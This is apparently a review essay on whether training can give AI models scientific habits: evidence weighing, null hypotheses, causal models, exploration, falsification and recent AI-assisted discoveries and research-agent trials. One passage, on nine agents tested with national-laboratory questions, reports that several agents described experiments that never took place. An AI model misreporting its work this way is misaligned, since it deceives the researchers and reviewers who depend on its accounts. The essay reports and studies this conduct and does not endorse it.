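These results show that models can weigh evidence correctly when someone has already listed the hypotheses and stated how likely each result would be. In ordinary research, nobody supplies those numbers. To use Bayes' rule on the tendon question, an agent must first think of the possibility that two labels are swapped, then judge how often that happens. Battleday and Gershman would say that ProteinWorld tests only the easy problem of science.

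Models can also give new data too much weight. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) tested whether models' changes of mind were predictable. A rational person's shouldn't be, because if they expect tomorrow's result to raise their estimate, they should raise it today. The models' beliefs moved predictably, and every model overreacted on every dataset for which the study could measure beliefs. The largest changes came with the first data. A general tendency to disregard evidence cannot explain this, so it probably doesn't fully explain Zhang and Li's results either.

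### Proposing that there is no effect

Scientists must also decide which hypotheses to test. A null hypothesis states that an expected effect does not exist, such as that a drug makes no difference. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared hypotheses from scientists and models. The group includes James Evans, who also worked on the analysis of 41 million papers. They started with 121,640 recent preprints, papers posted before publication, in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. A model extracted each paper's question and background but left out its hypotheses. The researchers then asked 26 language models to propose hypotheses and invited the papers' authors to rate five of them. Of the 6,749 scientists who took part, 5,259 gave usable ratings.

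The scientists had predicted the absence of an effect in only 0.8% of their papers, and every model made this prediction far less often. In 90.6% of the papers where the scientists had proposed a null hypothesis, no model proposed one. Giving the models more of the paper or access to the web did not close the gap.

Bao and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not quite fair to the models. A scientist may predict no effect because preliminary results, which the models did not have, already suggest it. The study also asked each model only once, without the back-and-forth of a real project. However, models that reason before answering proposed hypotheses as varied as the scientists' own, while models without this ability tended to propose hypotheses similar to one another.

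Models also tended not to reject ideas when they acted as judges. They rated almost every hypothesis as fairly good, whereas the scientists gave weak ones low scores. The models also rated model-generated hypotheses as more novel than the scientists' own. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, gave the models' hypotheses an average novelty score of 6.67 out of 9 and the scientists' hypotheses 4.36. No model judge's ratings had a correlation above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

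Bao and colleagues then trained a reward model, a model that gives each idea a score, on the scientists' ratings. It learns from pairs of ideas that the same scientist rated differently. If the ideas have scores s₁ and s₂, the model predicts that the scientist prefers the first with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(s₁ − s₂)).

If one idea scores one point higher than another, the predicted chance that the scientist chose it is 73%. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the scientists' choices. The biology version picked the idea that the scientist had rated as more novel in 69% of pairs not used in training, while the best existing reward model did no better than chance.

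For comparison, two reviewers of the same pair of conference papers agreed on which was better 61% of the time. The reward model's score is higher, but its task was easier in one way, because it compared ideas about one research question, rated by a single person. Its skill was also narrow, since versions trained only on novelty were right about feasibility just 41 to 49% of the time, slightly worse than tossing a coin.

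The reward model learns scientists' taste, including their caution. When scientists decided whether they wanted to pursue an idea, how likely it was to be true counted about two and a half times as much as its novelty. A system trained to please them might therefore avoid the unlikely ideas that occasionally matter most.

### Narrow training or too much knowledge?

The clearest case for blaming the training objective is that models rarely propose null hypotheses, which say that an effect is absent. Journals prefer positive results, so scientists leave many failed experiments unpublished, and a model trained to predict published text sees few of them. Bao and colleagues think this may explain the shortage. Later training to please users might add to the problem, but models without that training did not consistently propose more null hypotheses.

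Rewarding only correct answers could also explain some of what Zhang and Li found. On an ordinary benchmark question, remembering PECAM1 gets the same reward as analysing the data and takes less work. An agent could then rely on memory, which would work until somebody changed the data. But this is only a plausible explanation, because none of these studies trained models on different objectives and compared the results. The agents' broad knowledge was also partly responsible, since they could answer 83% of the questions without data only after learning a great deal of biology from varied text.

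It is also unclear whether scientists would do better. Neither Ríos-García and colleagues nor Zhang and Li gave their problems to people. Filbry and colleagues compared models with a mathematical ideal that people do not reach either. Only Bao and colleagues compared models directly with scientists. *Evaluating Inquiry Learning in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) found that agents exploring simple equations settled on a hypothesis early and read later evidence as support for it. The study compares this to the confirmation bias other researchers have found in people. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on how people respond to advice from an AI, the 377 participants left their beliefs unchanged 78.6% of the time. They were not scientists weighing data, and they may have had good reason to distrust the advice.

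Dunbar's immunologists followed up most of the results that contradicted their hypotheses, but they worked on their own projects, with colleagues to question them. The agents worked alone on somebody else's data. Researchers could make a fairer comparison by giving biologists the tendon file with the two genes swapped and counting how many answer PAX7, how many answer PECAM1, and how many report that the labels look wrong.

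## Can scientific habits be trained into models, and do they carry over?

The fourth premise is that developers could give AI systems whatever lets scientists generalise. Researchers have tried to train several of scientists' habits into models, including running experiments, trying to refute a guess and keeping track of hypotheses. These habits must also carry over to other tasks. If a model learns to challenge its guesses only about number puzzles, the training has produced another narrow ability.

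### Why an adaptable agent needs to know causes

A causal model describes what affects what, so it can predict what happens when somebody changes part of a system. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that an agent must have learned such a model if it keeps making good decisions under a wide enough range of changes. One of their examples is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have received a particular treatment. The doctor cannot relearn the job by making random decisions and watching the patients, so doing well from the start requires knowing how the treatment affects diseases and how those diseases produce symptoms.

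The theorem measures decisions by their regret:

regret = expected score of the best possible decisions − expected score of the agent's decisions.

If an agent has no regret under any of the changes, its decisions are enough to reconstruct the causes of everything that affects its score. If it has a little regret, the reconstruction is approximate, and the error grows in proportion to the regret.

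The proof reconstructs the causes by finding the points at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose an agent earns a point for correctly predicting whether a lamp will be on. You force the switch up, and you tell the agent that you will also force the lamp off with some probability. The agent predicts "on" until that probability reaches 37.5%, then changes to "off". For a perfect agent, this means the lamp then has an even chance of being on. If p is the chance that the lamp comes on when you leave it alone,

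(1 − 0.375) × p = 0.5,

so p is 80%. A similar procedure with the switch down shows how much difference the switch makes.

The theorem makes three demanding assumptions: the agent can cope with changes to every relevant variable in its environment, the best decision depends on how that environment behaves, and the agent's decision does not affect the things that determine its score. A prediction about a lamp meets this last condition, but an experiment or a move in a game usually does not. Richens and Everitt expected that they could remove this restriction, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper in which, according to its title, the result holds "even under mediation", meaning for decisions that do affect the environment. The theorem also allows for rare exceptions, such as a cause that makes an outcome more variable without changing its average.

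This result counts against the first premise. An agent may have only one objective, a high score on a single task, but if it keeps that score high under enough changes in conditions, it has the information it needs to pursue other goals in the same environment. Richens and Everitt suggest this could explain how general competence arises from narrow training objectives. The breadth comes from the variety of conditions, much as a language model's breadth seems to come from the variety of its training text.

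But the theorem does not show that ordinary training will produce such an agent. Some data do not contain enough information. For example, a record of how often two things occur together usually cannot show which one causes the other. The theorem also shows only that an observer could recover a causal model from the agent's decisions, not that the agent will use that model when it learns something new.

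### Looking for what stays the same

One way to get closer to causes is to look for relationships that hold everywhere. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues turned this into a training method in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019). They divide the training data into environments, such as photographs from different places, and split the network into two parts. The first part, Φ, extracts features from the input, and the second, w, turns the features into an answer. If Rₑ is the error in environment e, training should

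minimise Σₑ Rₑ(w∘Φ), where w also minimises Rₑ(w∘Φ) in each environment on its own.

The second condition rules out features whose reliability varies between regions. In the cows and camels example, suppose the background predicts the right animal 99% of the time in one region and 93% in another, while the animal's shape predicts it 95% of the time in both. Ordinary training on equal numbers of photographs from each region would favour the background, which is right 96% of the time on average. But a network that relied on the background should be 99% confident in the first region and 93% confident in the second, so no single w is best in both. A network that relied on shape should be 95% confident in both regions, so the same w is best in each.

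Two of the method's four inventors, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, then tested it against many rivals in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020). For each of seven image collections, they trained models on images from some sources and tested them on images from a source they had left out. They tuned ordinary training, which minimises the average error, as carefully as the special methods, and none of those methods clearly beat it.

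The idea could still be right. With only a handful of sources, accidental features may also stay the same across all of them, and the method cannot distinguish these from causes. Richens and Everitt's theorem requires success under a far wider range of changes than these collections contain.

### Learning to experiment by watching

An experiment can show which of two things causes the other when passive records cannot. During pre-training, language models read about other people's experiments but do not run their own. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) asked whether an agent could learn to be a scientist just by reading a textbook about past experiments.

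Their simplest system has five variables, A to E, some of which affect others. In the first phase, an agent can set each variable in turn and watch what happens to the rest. In the second, it has to make one variable as high as possible. The researchers recorded an expert program doing both phases and trained a network only to imitate it. In every training recording, D had no effect on E, even indirectly.

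They then tested the network on systems in which E depended most strongly on a chain of causes that included D. The network experimented, found the new connection and used it, earning close to the maximum reward. It matched the expert's choices more closely than simple rules such as repeating whichever action had produced the highest value of E.

A larger version had ten variables, with a signal marking the five that mattered. The network learned to set each of those five once and ignore the others, even for combinations that had never appeared in training. It had therefore learned a procedure it could apply to new systems. But the procedure was simple, and because of the signal, the network didn't have to decide what might be relevant, which scientists often find hardest.

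Explanations made a large difference in another task, where objects vary in colour, shape and texture and the agent has to find out which property earns a reward. Lampinen and colleagues gave the language model Chinchilla four worked examples in which the answer was always one of two properties, then tested it on cases where the answer was the third. Chinchilla succeeded only when the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning.

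Explanations could also affect which solution a network learned when several fitted the data equally well. In one set of recordings, the rewarded object was always unusual in colour, shape and texture at once, so nothing showed which property mattered. Networks that also learned to predict explanations about either shape or texture later chose objects by that property. Scientific writing is full of such explanations, which may be one reason predicting text teaches a model more than predicting a list of planetary positions.

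### Exploration across different games

Lampinen's five-variable systems all work in much the same way. Carrying exploration from one game to another is harder. Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues tried this in *Training a Generally Curious Agent* (2025), using ten kinds of text game that require a player to gather information, including Twenty Questions, Wordle, Battleship and a murder mystery. They had a Llama model with 8 billion weights make many attempts at each puzzle, then trained it to prefer its best attempt, the one that succeeded in the fewest turns, to a randomly chosen worse one. Training on all ten kinds of game raised the average success rate by 47% relative to its original value.

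To measure transfer, the researchers trained the model on nine of ten kinds of game and tested it on the one left out. In one game, the player has 20 tries to find which of several options gives the highest average reward. The model's success rate at this game rose from 42.25% to 62.25% without any practice at it. In Mastermind, where the player works out a secret code, success barely improved. This is surprising because the model had practised Wordle, which also tells the player how close each guess is to the answer, but games that look alike can require different skills.

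Ordinary RL gives an agent little reason to explore, because an attempt that fails but reveals a lot usually earns nothing. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, gave their agent up to three attempts at each task and had it write notes after each failure. Early attempts then shared in the rewards of later ones:

credit for attempt 1 = its own reward + 0.6 × reward of attempt 2 + 0.36 × reward of attempt 3.

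A failed first attempt earns 0.6 instead of 0 if it leads to success on the second, where a success is worth 1. With the same number of training attempts as ordinary RL, this method raised a small Qwen model's success rate by 11 percentage points on Sokoban, 14 on Minesweeper and 19 on WebShop. It also did better than ordinary RL on harder tasks and on tasks the model hadn't been trained on.

Developers can also reward exploration directly. In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) listed things to discover in each simulated environment, such as places, objects and ways to use them, and scored agents by the fraction they found when they had no task to do. Agents trained only to complete tasks tended to stop early or keep returning to the same few places. The researchers then alternated between rewarding completed tasks and rewarding discoveries. These agents explored more widely,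 and they did better at tasks when they could first look around and write down what they had learned.

This fits the first premise well, since agents learned to explore only when the objective rewarded it. It also supports the fourth, because developers fixed the problem by adding another objective. But that objective depends on a list of things worth discovering. The designers of a simulated kitchen can write such a list, but in research nobody knows what belongs on it.

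### Trying to refute a guess

In Peter Wason's number task, people tend to test only examples that fit their guess. The task is now also used to test language models. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) used it to measure whether models try to refute their guesses, whether advice helps, and whether training can replace the advice.

A model is given three whole numbers that fit a hidden rule. For 45 rounds, it alternates between guessing the rule and proposing three new numbers, and it is told whether the new numbers fit. Each starting set fits at least four plausible rules. For example, 97, 67, 37 fits "all prime", "all positive", "never increasing" and "contains a prime". The model succeeds if it states the right rule at any point, even if it later gives a different one.

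The researchers measured the bias by dividing the number of tests that did not fit the model's current guess by the number that did. In Wason's study, people who got the rule right on their first announcement had a ratio of 1.79, and the others had 0.24. All eleven model setups had ratios below 1. Qwen3-32B, when it reasoned at length before answering, had a ratio of 0.14, or about one test that did not fit its guess for every seven that did.

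Jhaveri and colleagues then tried two prompts based on techniques psychologists developed for people. In *Think-in-Opposites*, the model has to pick a feature of the example and propose numbers with the opposite feature. If the example is 12, −36, −36, where the last two numbers are equal, the model might test 2, 4, 6, where they differ. If the new numbers fit the rule, the rule probably doesn't depend on the last two being equal.

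*Dual-Goal* gives the model two rules to find instead of one. Sets that fit the original rule are called DAX, and all others are called MED. The model has to describe both kinds, and the feedback is "DAX" or "MED" instead of "yes" or "no". A set that breaks the original rule is now an example of MED, which the model is also trying to describe.

The Think-in-Opposites and Dual-Goal prompts raised the average success rate from 42% to 56% in the six setups that reasoned before answering. In the other five setups, average success was 19% with the ordinary prompt, rose to 25% with Think-in-Opposites and fell to 13% with Dual-Goal. The best prompt also depended on the rule. When the rule concerned positive and negative numbers, Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 40% of the time with either the ordinary prompt or Think-in-Opposites, and 93% with Dual-Goal. With rules about odd and even numbers, Dual-Goal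 reduced its success rate from 87% to 53%.

Success also depended on things other than seeking refutation. Reasoning before answering raised Qwen3-32B's success from 33% to 41%, even though its ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14. The task also favours tests that try to refute the current guess, because most of its hidden rules, like Wason's, are broad.

### From number puzzles to machines and mathematics

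Advice in a prompt disappears when the prompt changes. To make the habit last, Jhaveri and colleagues used distillation, training one model (the student) on the output of another (the teacher). The teacher played 1,600 games with the Think-in-Opposites prompt. The student saw the same games with the ordinary prompt and learned to reproduce the teacher's reasoning and its next test. The games gave 72,000 examples of choosing a test, including many from games that the teacher never solved. The student did not train on the teacher's guesses about the rule.

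The table shows success rates for student models that learned from a teacher of their own size or, in the last row, from a larger one. None of the students were given the Think-in-Opposites prompt during these tests. The Blicket test, originally designed for children, uses a machine that lights up when certain objects are on it. The player must work out which objects matter and whether the machine needs any one of them, all of them or exactly one.

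| Student and teacher | Number rules, before | Number rules, after | Blicket test, before | Blicket test, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, taught by Qwen3-8B | 21% | 35% | 32% | 34% |
| Qwen3-32B, taught by Qwen3-32B | 41% | 64% | 57% | 77% |
| Qwen3-8B, taught by Qwen3-32B | 21% | 59% | 32% | 38% |

For the larger student, the habit clearly carried over. Giving the untrained model a version of the Think-in-Opposites prompt for the Blicket test raised its success to 86%, and training on number rules alone achieved about two-thirds of that gain. The smaller student's results on the Blicket test could be due to chance. Even when a larger teacher almost tripled that student's success with number rules, its success on the Blicket test rose by only 6 points.

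The pattern reversed in mathematics. Each model was told when its answer to a contest problem was wrong and had up to five more attempts. The trained 8B model eventually solved 60% of the problems from AIME 2025, a difficult school competition, compared with 33% for the original model. On a second, harder set, it solved 40%, compared with 30% for the original. The 32B model's gains were too small to distinguish from chance, perhaps because it already solved 73% of the AIME problems.

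It is unclear how much of the smaller model's gain came from a habit of seeking refutation. The researchers told the model that it was wrong, so it did not have to find the refutation itself. In this test, they also did not compare it with a model trained on the same number games without the Think-in-Opposites prompt. Practice at long games with feedback might have made any model more willing to change its approach. Jhaveri and colleagues leave scientific discovery for future work.

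### Making the procedure compulsory

Developers can also build a habit into the scaffold, so that the agent has to follow it. The materials-science agents in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* work under the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol. An agent gives each new hypothesis a probability, which it can change only by attaching a piece of evidence and certifying that it is sound. It can call a hypothesis supported only at 80% or above and refuted only at 20% or below. If it can't test a hypothesis any further, it has to shelve the hypothesis and give a reason. It cannot refine or merge a hypothesis until it has attached some evidence or reached a verdict.

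The agents worked on three research questions about a computer model of the forces between atoms. They had to find out which crystal structure the model favours for each compound in a family, and why. On one question, the agent gave a plausible textbook explanation a probability of 50%, then lowered it to 14% in light of the evidence. The probability it gave a refined version fell from 58% to 18%. These failures led the agent to look elsewhere, and it found an exception that became part of its final rule. It also tested each final rule by predicting the structures of compounds it had not yet examined.

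For comparison, another agent with the same language model and computing tools made and revised plans without the protocol. Of its recorded steps, 83% were tests and none were belief updates. The agent with the protocol usually updated a belief after recording evidence. However, the protocol counts each new probability the agent enters as a belief update, and the planning agent had nowhere to enter one. The comparison therefore shows that the agent used the protocol, but not that it reasoned better. The study did not compare the accuracy of the two agents' answers.

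The agent also judged its own evidence, which could allow the bias that the protocol is meant to prevent. No hypothesis that started with a probability above 70% ended below 50%. Either the agent gave high probabilities only to good ideas, or it did not test its favourites hard enough. The paper raises both possibilities and suggests having a second agent check the evidence.

The same protocol worked for all three questions without changes, so the procedure is general, but the agent has not learned it. Ríos-García and colleagues found that the choice of scaffold explained little of their agents' success, though they compared only two simple ones. A fair test of this protocol would have to measure whether agents reach correct conclusions more often when they use it.

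### Reusing the results of old experiments

Scientists also learn from records of what other people have tried. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied whether a language model can do this in AI research, where changes to a model's training are easy to propose but expensive to test. They collected 2,653 records of real experiments from nine research setups. The experiments used almost 172,000 hours of computing on Nvidia's H100 chips. Each record describes a change, such as a new learning schedule, and whether it helped.

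In the main test of transfer, Claude Opus 5 predicted how well 71 changes would work in one pre-training setup. Its prompt contained 244 records from four other setups and none from that setup. Across five such tests, the average correlation between its ranking of the changes and the true ranking rose from 0.63 without records to 0.73 with them, and the correlation rose in every test.

Claude also made better choices with the records. When it picked three changes out of 16, the gap between its best pick and the best change available was 52% smaller on average with the records, though one of the five setups showed no benefit.

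A simple statistical method that assumed a change would do what similar changes had done elsewhere predicted poorly, with an average correlation of only 0.36. In one case, it predicted that a variant of a training method called Muon would help, because similar variants had helped in other setups. But this setup already used Muon, and the variant made the results worse. Claude had predicted almost exactly that loss even without the records. Unlike the statistical method, Claude could use the description of the setup to judge whether an old result was likely to apply.

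This is real research, but the experience carried over only between similar setups, since all five trained small language models to predict the next token. Claude also saw the records only in its prompt, so the result shows that a model can use experimental experience, not that it has become a better researcher. Wang and colleagues propose training models on such records as a next step.

### How far each habit travelled

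The habits that researchers trained into models mostly carried over to new cases of a familiar problem, and some carried over to different puzzles. Lampinen's networks could experiment on new causal systems of the same general kind. Training in exploration on text games and in refutation on number games sometimes helped with a different game, depending on the game and the size of the model. Training models to look for constant features did not reliably beat ordinary training, even on new sources of images. Only the protocol and the old experimental records were applied to research problems, and developers supplied them through software or the prompt.

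Developers can add scientific habits on purpose, as the fourth premise requires, but nobody in these studies trained a habit on puzzles and then tested it in research. The models that learned habits were small by current standards, with at most 32 billion weights. Larger models might carry a habit further, as the larger Qwen model did on the Blicket test.

Habits may also matter less than relevant knowledge. In one of Wang and colleagues' setups, raising Claude's reasoning effort from the lowest level to the highest improved its correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding records from that setup at low effort raised it to 0.89. Schunn and Anderson's memory researchers also outperformed the other psychologists because they knew the subject better.

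## What do AI's own discoveries show?

In 2026, general-purpose AI models settled several well-known open problems. As far as their developers have disclosed, these models were trained in the usual way, with pre-training followed by RL. If such models make discoveries, scientists become a weaker counterexample, because ordinary training can produce at least some of what people admire in scientists. How much weaker depends on what people contributed to each discovery and whether the discovery required abilities that models supposedly lack.

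### A proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann formulated his hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which for numbers s greater than 1 is the sum

ζ(s) = 1/1ˢ + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …

Mathematicians extend the function to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. As Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, the hypothesis is that all the function's non-trivial zeros have a real part of 1/2. If it is true, it limits how unevenly the primes can be spread. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the standard estimate of that number could be off by no more than about 1.1 million.

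On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had made with Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that it proves the hypothesis exactly as experts had already written it in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and several separately written checkers accepted the proof.

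Alpöge himself contributed much to the most famous discovery. Torres (2026), in *No. 035* of the newsletter The Hallway Track, describes a Quanta Magazine report that contrasts Alpöge's months of expert guidance with 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of them from a single prompt. Outsiders cannot separate his ideas from Claude's, so OpenAI's less famous results are better evidence of what a model can do alone.

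Claude had already produced a smaller result about the zeta function in August, after the programmer Jarred Sumner asked it to try to resolve the Riemann hypothesis. It failed, but Anthropic describes the zeta function result as an "unintended byproduct" of the request. The paper, Claude (2026), credits the model with the argument and its verification, and Sumner with posing the problem and guiding the investigation. Alpöge and his colleague Ralph Furman studied the result and set it in context.

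### An algorithm, a signature scheme and new proteins

Three days after Alpöge released his proof, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted an algorithm for minimum spanning trees. Given the cost of building each possible road between towns, a minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of roads that connects every town. The new algorithm makes no random choices and finds the tree in linear time, so doubling the number of possible roads roughly doubles the running time. Computer scientists had wanted such an algorithm for decades.

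Khanna, Putterman and Song wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", namely OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, "with minimal human intellectual intervention". The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported this in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The three researchers verified, simplified and clarified what the model produced.

In July, Claude Mythos Preview found a weakness in HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers could not forge. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the model worked with one researcher, took 60 hours and cost about $100,000 to run. Its attack effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys, and HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day.

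OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026) describes how its general-purpose models used reasoning and code to design proteins that attach to a chosen target. Specialised biology models helped supply sequences and choose candidates. UA.News reported that about 11% of the designs bound their targets in laboratory tests. If each design independently had an 11% chance of binding, a laboratory that tested 20 of them would have about a 90% chance of finding at least one that binds.

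### AlphaFold stayed narrow

AlphaFold shows that a system can contribute to a major discovery without being general. It cannot prove a theorem or find a flaw in a signature scheme. *Quo Vadis?* (Jedlička, 2026) uses it as the main example of specialised scientific AI, which can be very sophisticated but usually works only in one well-defined area. AlphaFold's designers could train and test it on protein shapes that biologists had already measured by laborious methods such as X-ray crystallography.

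AlphaFold fits the first premise well, since its developers optimised for one target and got ability at it. The general-purpose models fit it less well, since GPT-6.2 contributed to both an algorithm and a set of proteins, and OpenAI did not have to build a separate system for each. However, the protein work also used specialised models, so it gives some support to Goldfeder and colleagues' case for specialisation.

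### Problems that somebody had already stated

In nearly all these cases, somebody had stated the problem in advance and there was a clear way to check the answer. In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) attribute the successes to these two conditions. They point out that AlphaFold solved a problem "formally stated for fifty years". They accept that AI agents are useful collaborators but deny that they are autonomous scientists, because people still choose the problem, provide the data and decide what counts as success.

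The mathematical discoveries do not refute Bisht and colleagues' argument, which exempts mathematics. A proof assistant such as Lean can check a proof within seconds, but in materials science, making a new compound can take months, and researchers must then interpret the measurements. GNoME, an AI system that searches for new crystals, predicted 2.2 million structures, of which other researchers had independently made 736 by the time its creators published. The gap shows how far prediction can outpace testing, but it does not give a success rate, because no one could try to make all the structures.

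*Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) draws the same contrast between mathematics and medicine. When checking is quick and easy, a system can generate many candidates and keep the ones that work. Suppose one idea in 1,000 is right. A program that checks 5,000 ideas has a 99% chance of finding at least one that is right, while a laboratory that tests 50 ideas in a year has a 5% chance. The ideas are equally good in both cases, so AI's faster progress in mathematics does not show that it has better ideas there.

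Bisht and colleagues also think that training pulls models towards consensus. They gave 12 models the text of 102 papers in materials science and biology and asked for new hypotheses extending each one. For the materials papers, ten hypotheses from one model amounted to about 2.9 distinct ideas. Taking one hypothesis from each of ten models raised this only to 3.6.

These figures compare models only with one another. When Bao and colleagues compared models with scientists, the models that reason before answering proposed hypotheses as varied as the scientists' own. Bisht and colleagues also cite Dunbar for the view that scientists revise their hypotheses mainly because they draw on distant fields, but the biologists Dunbar recorded hardly ever drew analogies from outside biology.

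*A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, in Smithsonian Magazine, reports that in July Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. A conjecture is a statement that mathematicians believe but have not proved, so a model that only repeated the consensus would have tried to prove this one.

Yang, Yin and Wu (2026), in *Discovery Foundation Models*, put the objection more formally. They describe an ordinary task as

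Q = (P, R, G, T, V),

where P is the problem, R is the way of representing it, G is the goal, T is the set of tools and V is the evaluator that judges the answer. A model searches for a solution while these stay fixed. In open-ended discovery, the problem, the representation and the evaluator may all have to change. If a representation leaves out a variable, no amount of searching will find an explanation that depends on it. Chemists who did not think that air could combine with metals were in this position before Lavoisier.

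Yang and colleagues have an interest in this conclusion because they are presenting their own discovery system, Zetema. But their notation helps show how far each result departs from an ordinary task. In August, Claude could not solve the problem Sumner had given it and found a different result, so P changed. The new result was still a theorem about the zeta function, written in existing mathematics, and could be proved in the usual way, so R and V stayed the same.

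### Does discovery need a new language?

The sociologist Harry Collins makes a version of the objection in *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*. He thinks computers can make discoveries in a closed space, where the data are clean or the rules are fixed. In the 1980s, people credited the program BACON with rediscovering Kepler's laws, but it received data that already fitted them, while Kepler had to decide which observations to trust.

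Collins calls molecular biology "hypernormal" science. Its researchers agree on what the basic entities are and how they relate, and machines can explore the possibilities faster than people can. He attributes AI's success with protein folding to this. In other sciences, communities of researchers are still deciding what to look for and what counts as a result, and they invent new language for problems that nobody foresaw. Collins argues that language belongs to groups, not individual brains, and that a language model only imitates a group's members by analysing what they have written. He therefore thinks AI cannot make a genuine scientific discovery unless it takes part in a community of working scientists.

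The proof of the Riemann hypothesis partly supports Collins. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge released no paper that a person could read. Torres (2026) reports in *No. 036* that mathematicians have since organised a project to extract a readable proof. If the code contains new concepts, people have yet to find and name them. But this also suggests that a discovery can come before the language for it, whereas Collins's argument requires the language to be part of making the discovery. And if what matters is belonging to a group, he also needs to explain why a group of AI agents could not develop its own terms.

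### Six days to answer a research question

The objection from stated problems fits the argument about narrow objectives. RL needs a way to score answers, and answers in mathematics and programming can be scored reliably. If the first premise is right, models trained on problems with checkable answers will become very good at such problems, including famous ones, but remain weaker at work that is hard to score. This prediction can be tested on open-ended research, but not with more mathematical discoveries.

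In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two AI papers that had been submitted to a conference but not yet made public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data a model receives have changed in kind. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 for using the model and more for computing. The original authors graded the agents' papers from 1 to 6, giving one a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

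The agents handled almost all the engineering themselves, including fixing crashed machines and running hundreds of experiments. They started with hypotheses much like the authors' own. But they tested the most ambitious idea first, on small or artificial datasets, and gave it up too soon, so they ended up with their weakest idea. The agent on the personas question had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent.

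AI reviewers found many of the faults that the authors later criticised. In about fifteen rounds of review, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. We cannot tell from this how good the reviewer was, because one that rejected everything would have done the same. The agents responded to the reviews mainly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, not by designing better experiments.

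Kirgis and colleagues gave the agents a problem to work on, but the agents failed because they could not judge when an experiment was good enough or when to start again. The objection from stated problems is therefore incomplete, because an agent can fail even on a stated question if answering it takes judgement that no simple check can replace.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and a different scaffold, nearly all of the same failures appeared again. But models have improved quickly since, and GPT-6 Astra does much better than Sol on scientific research tasks.

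Even so, Astra failed a later test of open-ended research. Le Fil IA's *Neuf agents d'IA testés en recherche autonome sur des questions ouvertes* (2026), an automated summary of a report in The Decoder, describes nine agents that worked on open questions from US national laboratories. None of their 135 submissions met all the experts' requirements, though Astra's were the best. An integrity check rejected 114 of the papers, and several agents had reported experiments that never took place.

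### A society of 936 agents

Scientists rarely work alone, so a fairer test would have the agents work together. Schmidgall, Ahmad and 41 co-authors did this in *A Society of AI Scientists* (2026). Over twelve weeks, 936 agents in 35 laboratories produced 936 studies, shared them on a server and reviewed one another's work. They exchanged about 9,500 messages in 229 chat rooms they set up themselves. People ran the laboratories and chose the research topics, but were not supposed to write code or edit papers, according to Maier's *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (2026).

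In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims, often within hours of posting them. Torres reports that raters in a blind comparison scored the agents' studies higher than recent human preprints on rigour and on not overstating claims, but lower on novelty and significance. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) adds that the agents introduced far fewer new concepts.

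The agents' rigour is surprising because Ríos-García and colleagues found that agents often ignore evidence. The setting probably helped, since an invented experiment would have been easier to catch than in the national laboratories' test. The agents kept a record linking 1.92 million reported numbers to their source files, and most of the studies were about fairly small language models, so anyone could check a result by running the code.

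Working as a community seems to have helped the agents correct mistakes, as it helps scientists, but their ideas were still less novel than scientists' ideas. This may be partly because people chose the topics and the agents could run only a limited range of experiments.

### Choosing what is worth doing

Researchers often call the ability to choose promising work "taste". *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured it with 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. Experienced researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The test used only the judgements they were strongly confident in. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the same proposal as the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for a human researcher.

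With only 92 pairs, the margin of error on Fable 5's score is about ten percentage points either way, so it may have done little better than chance. Newer models have not clearly improved. In November, Sarah Wang reported that GPT-6.2 Astra did worse than chance (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, 2026). The same model had supplied the main ideas for the spanning tree algorithm, so it can evidently have excellent ideas about a stated problem without sharing experts' views on which projects to pursue.

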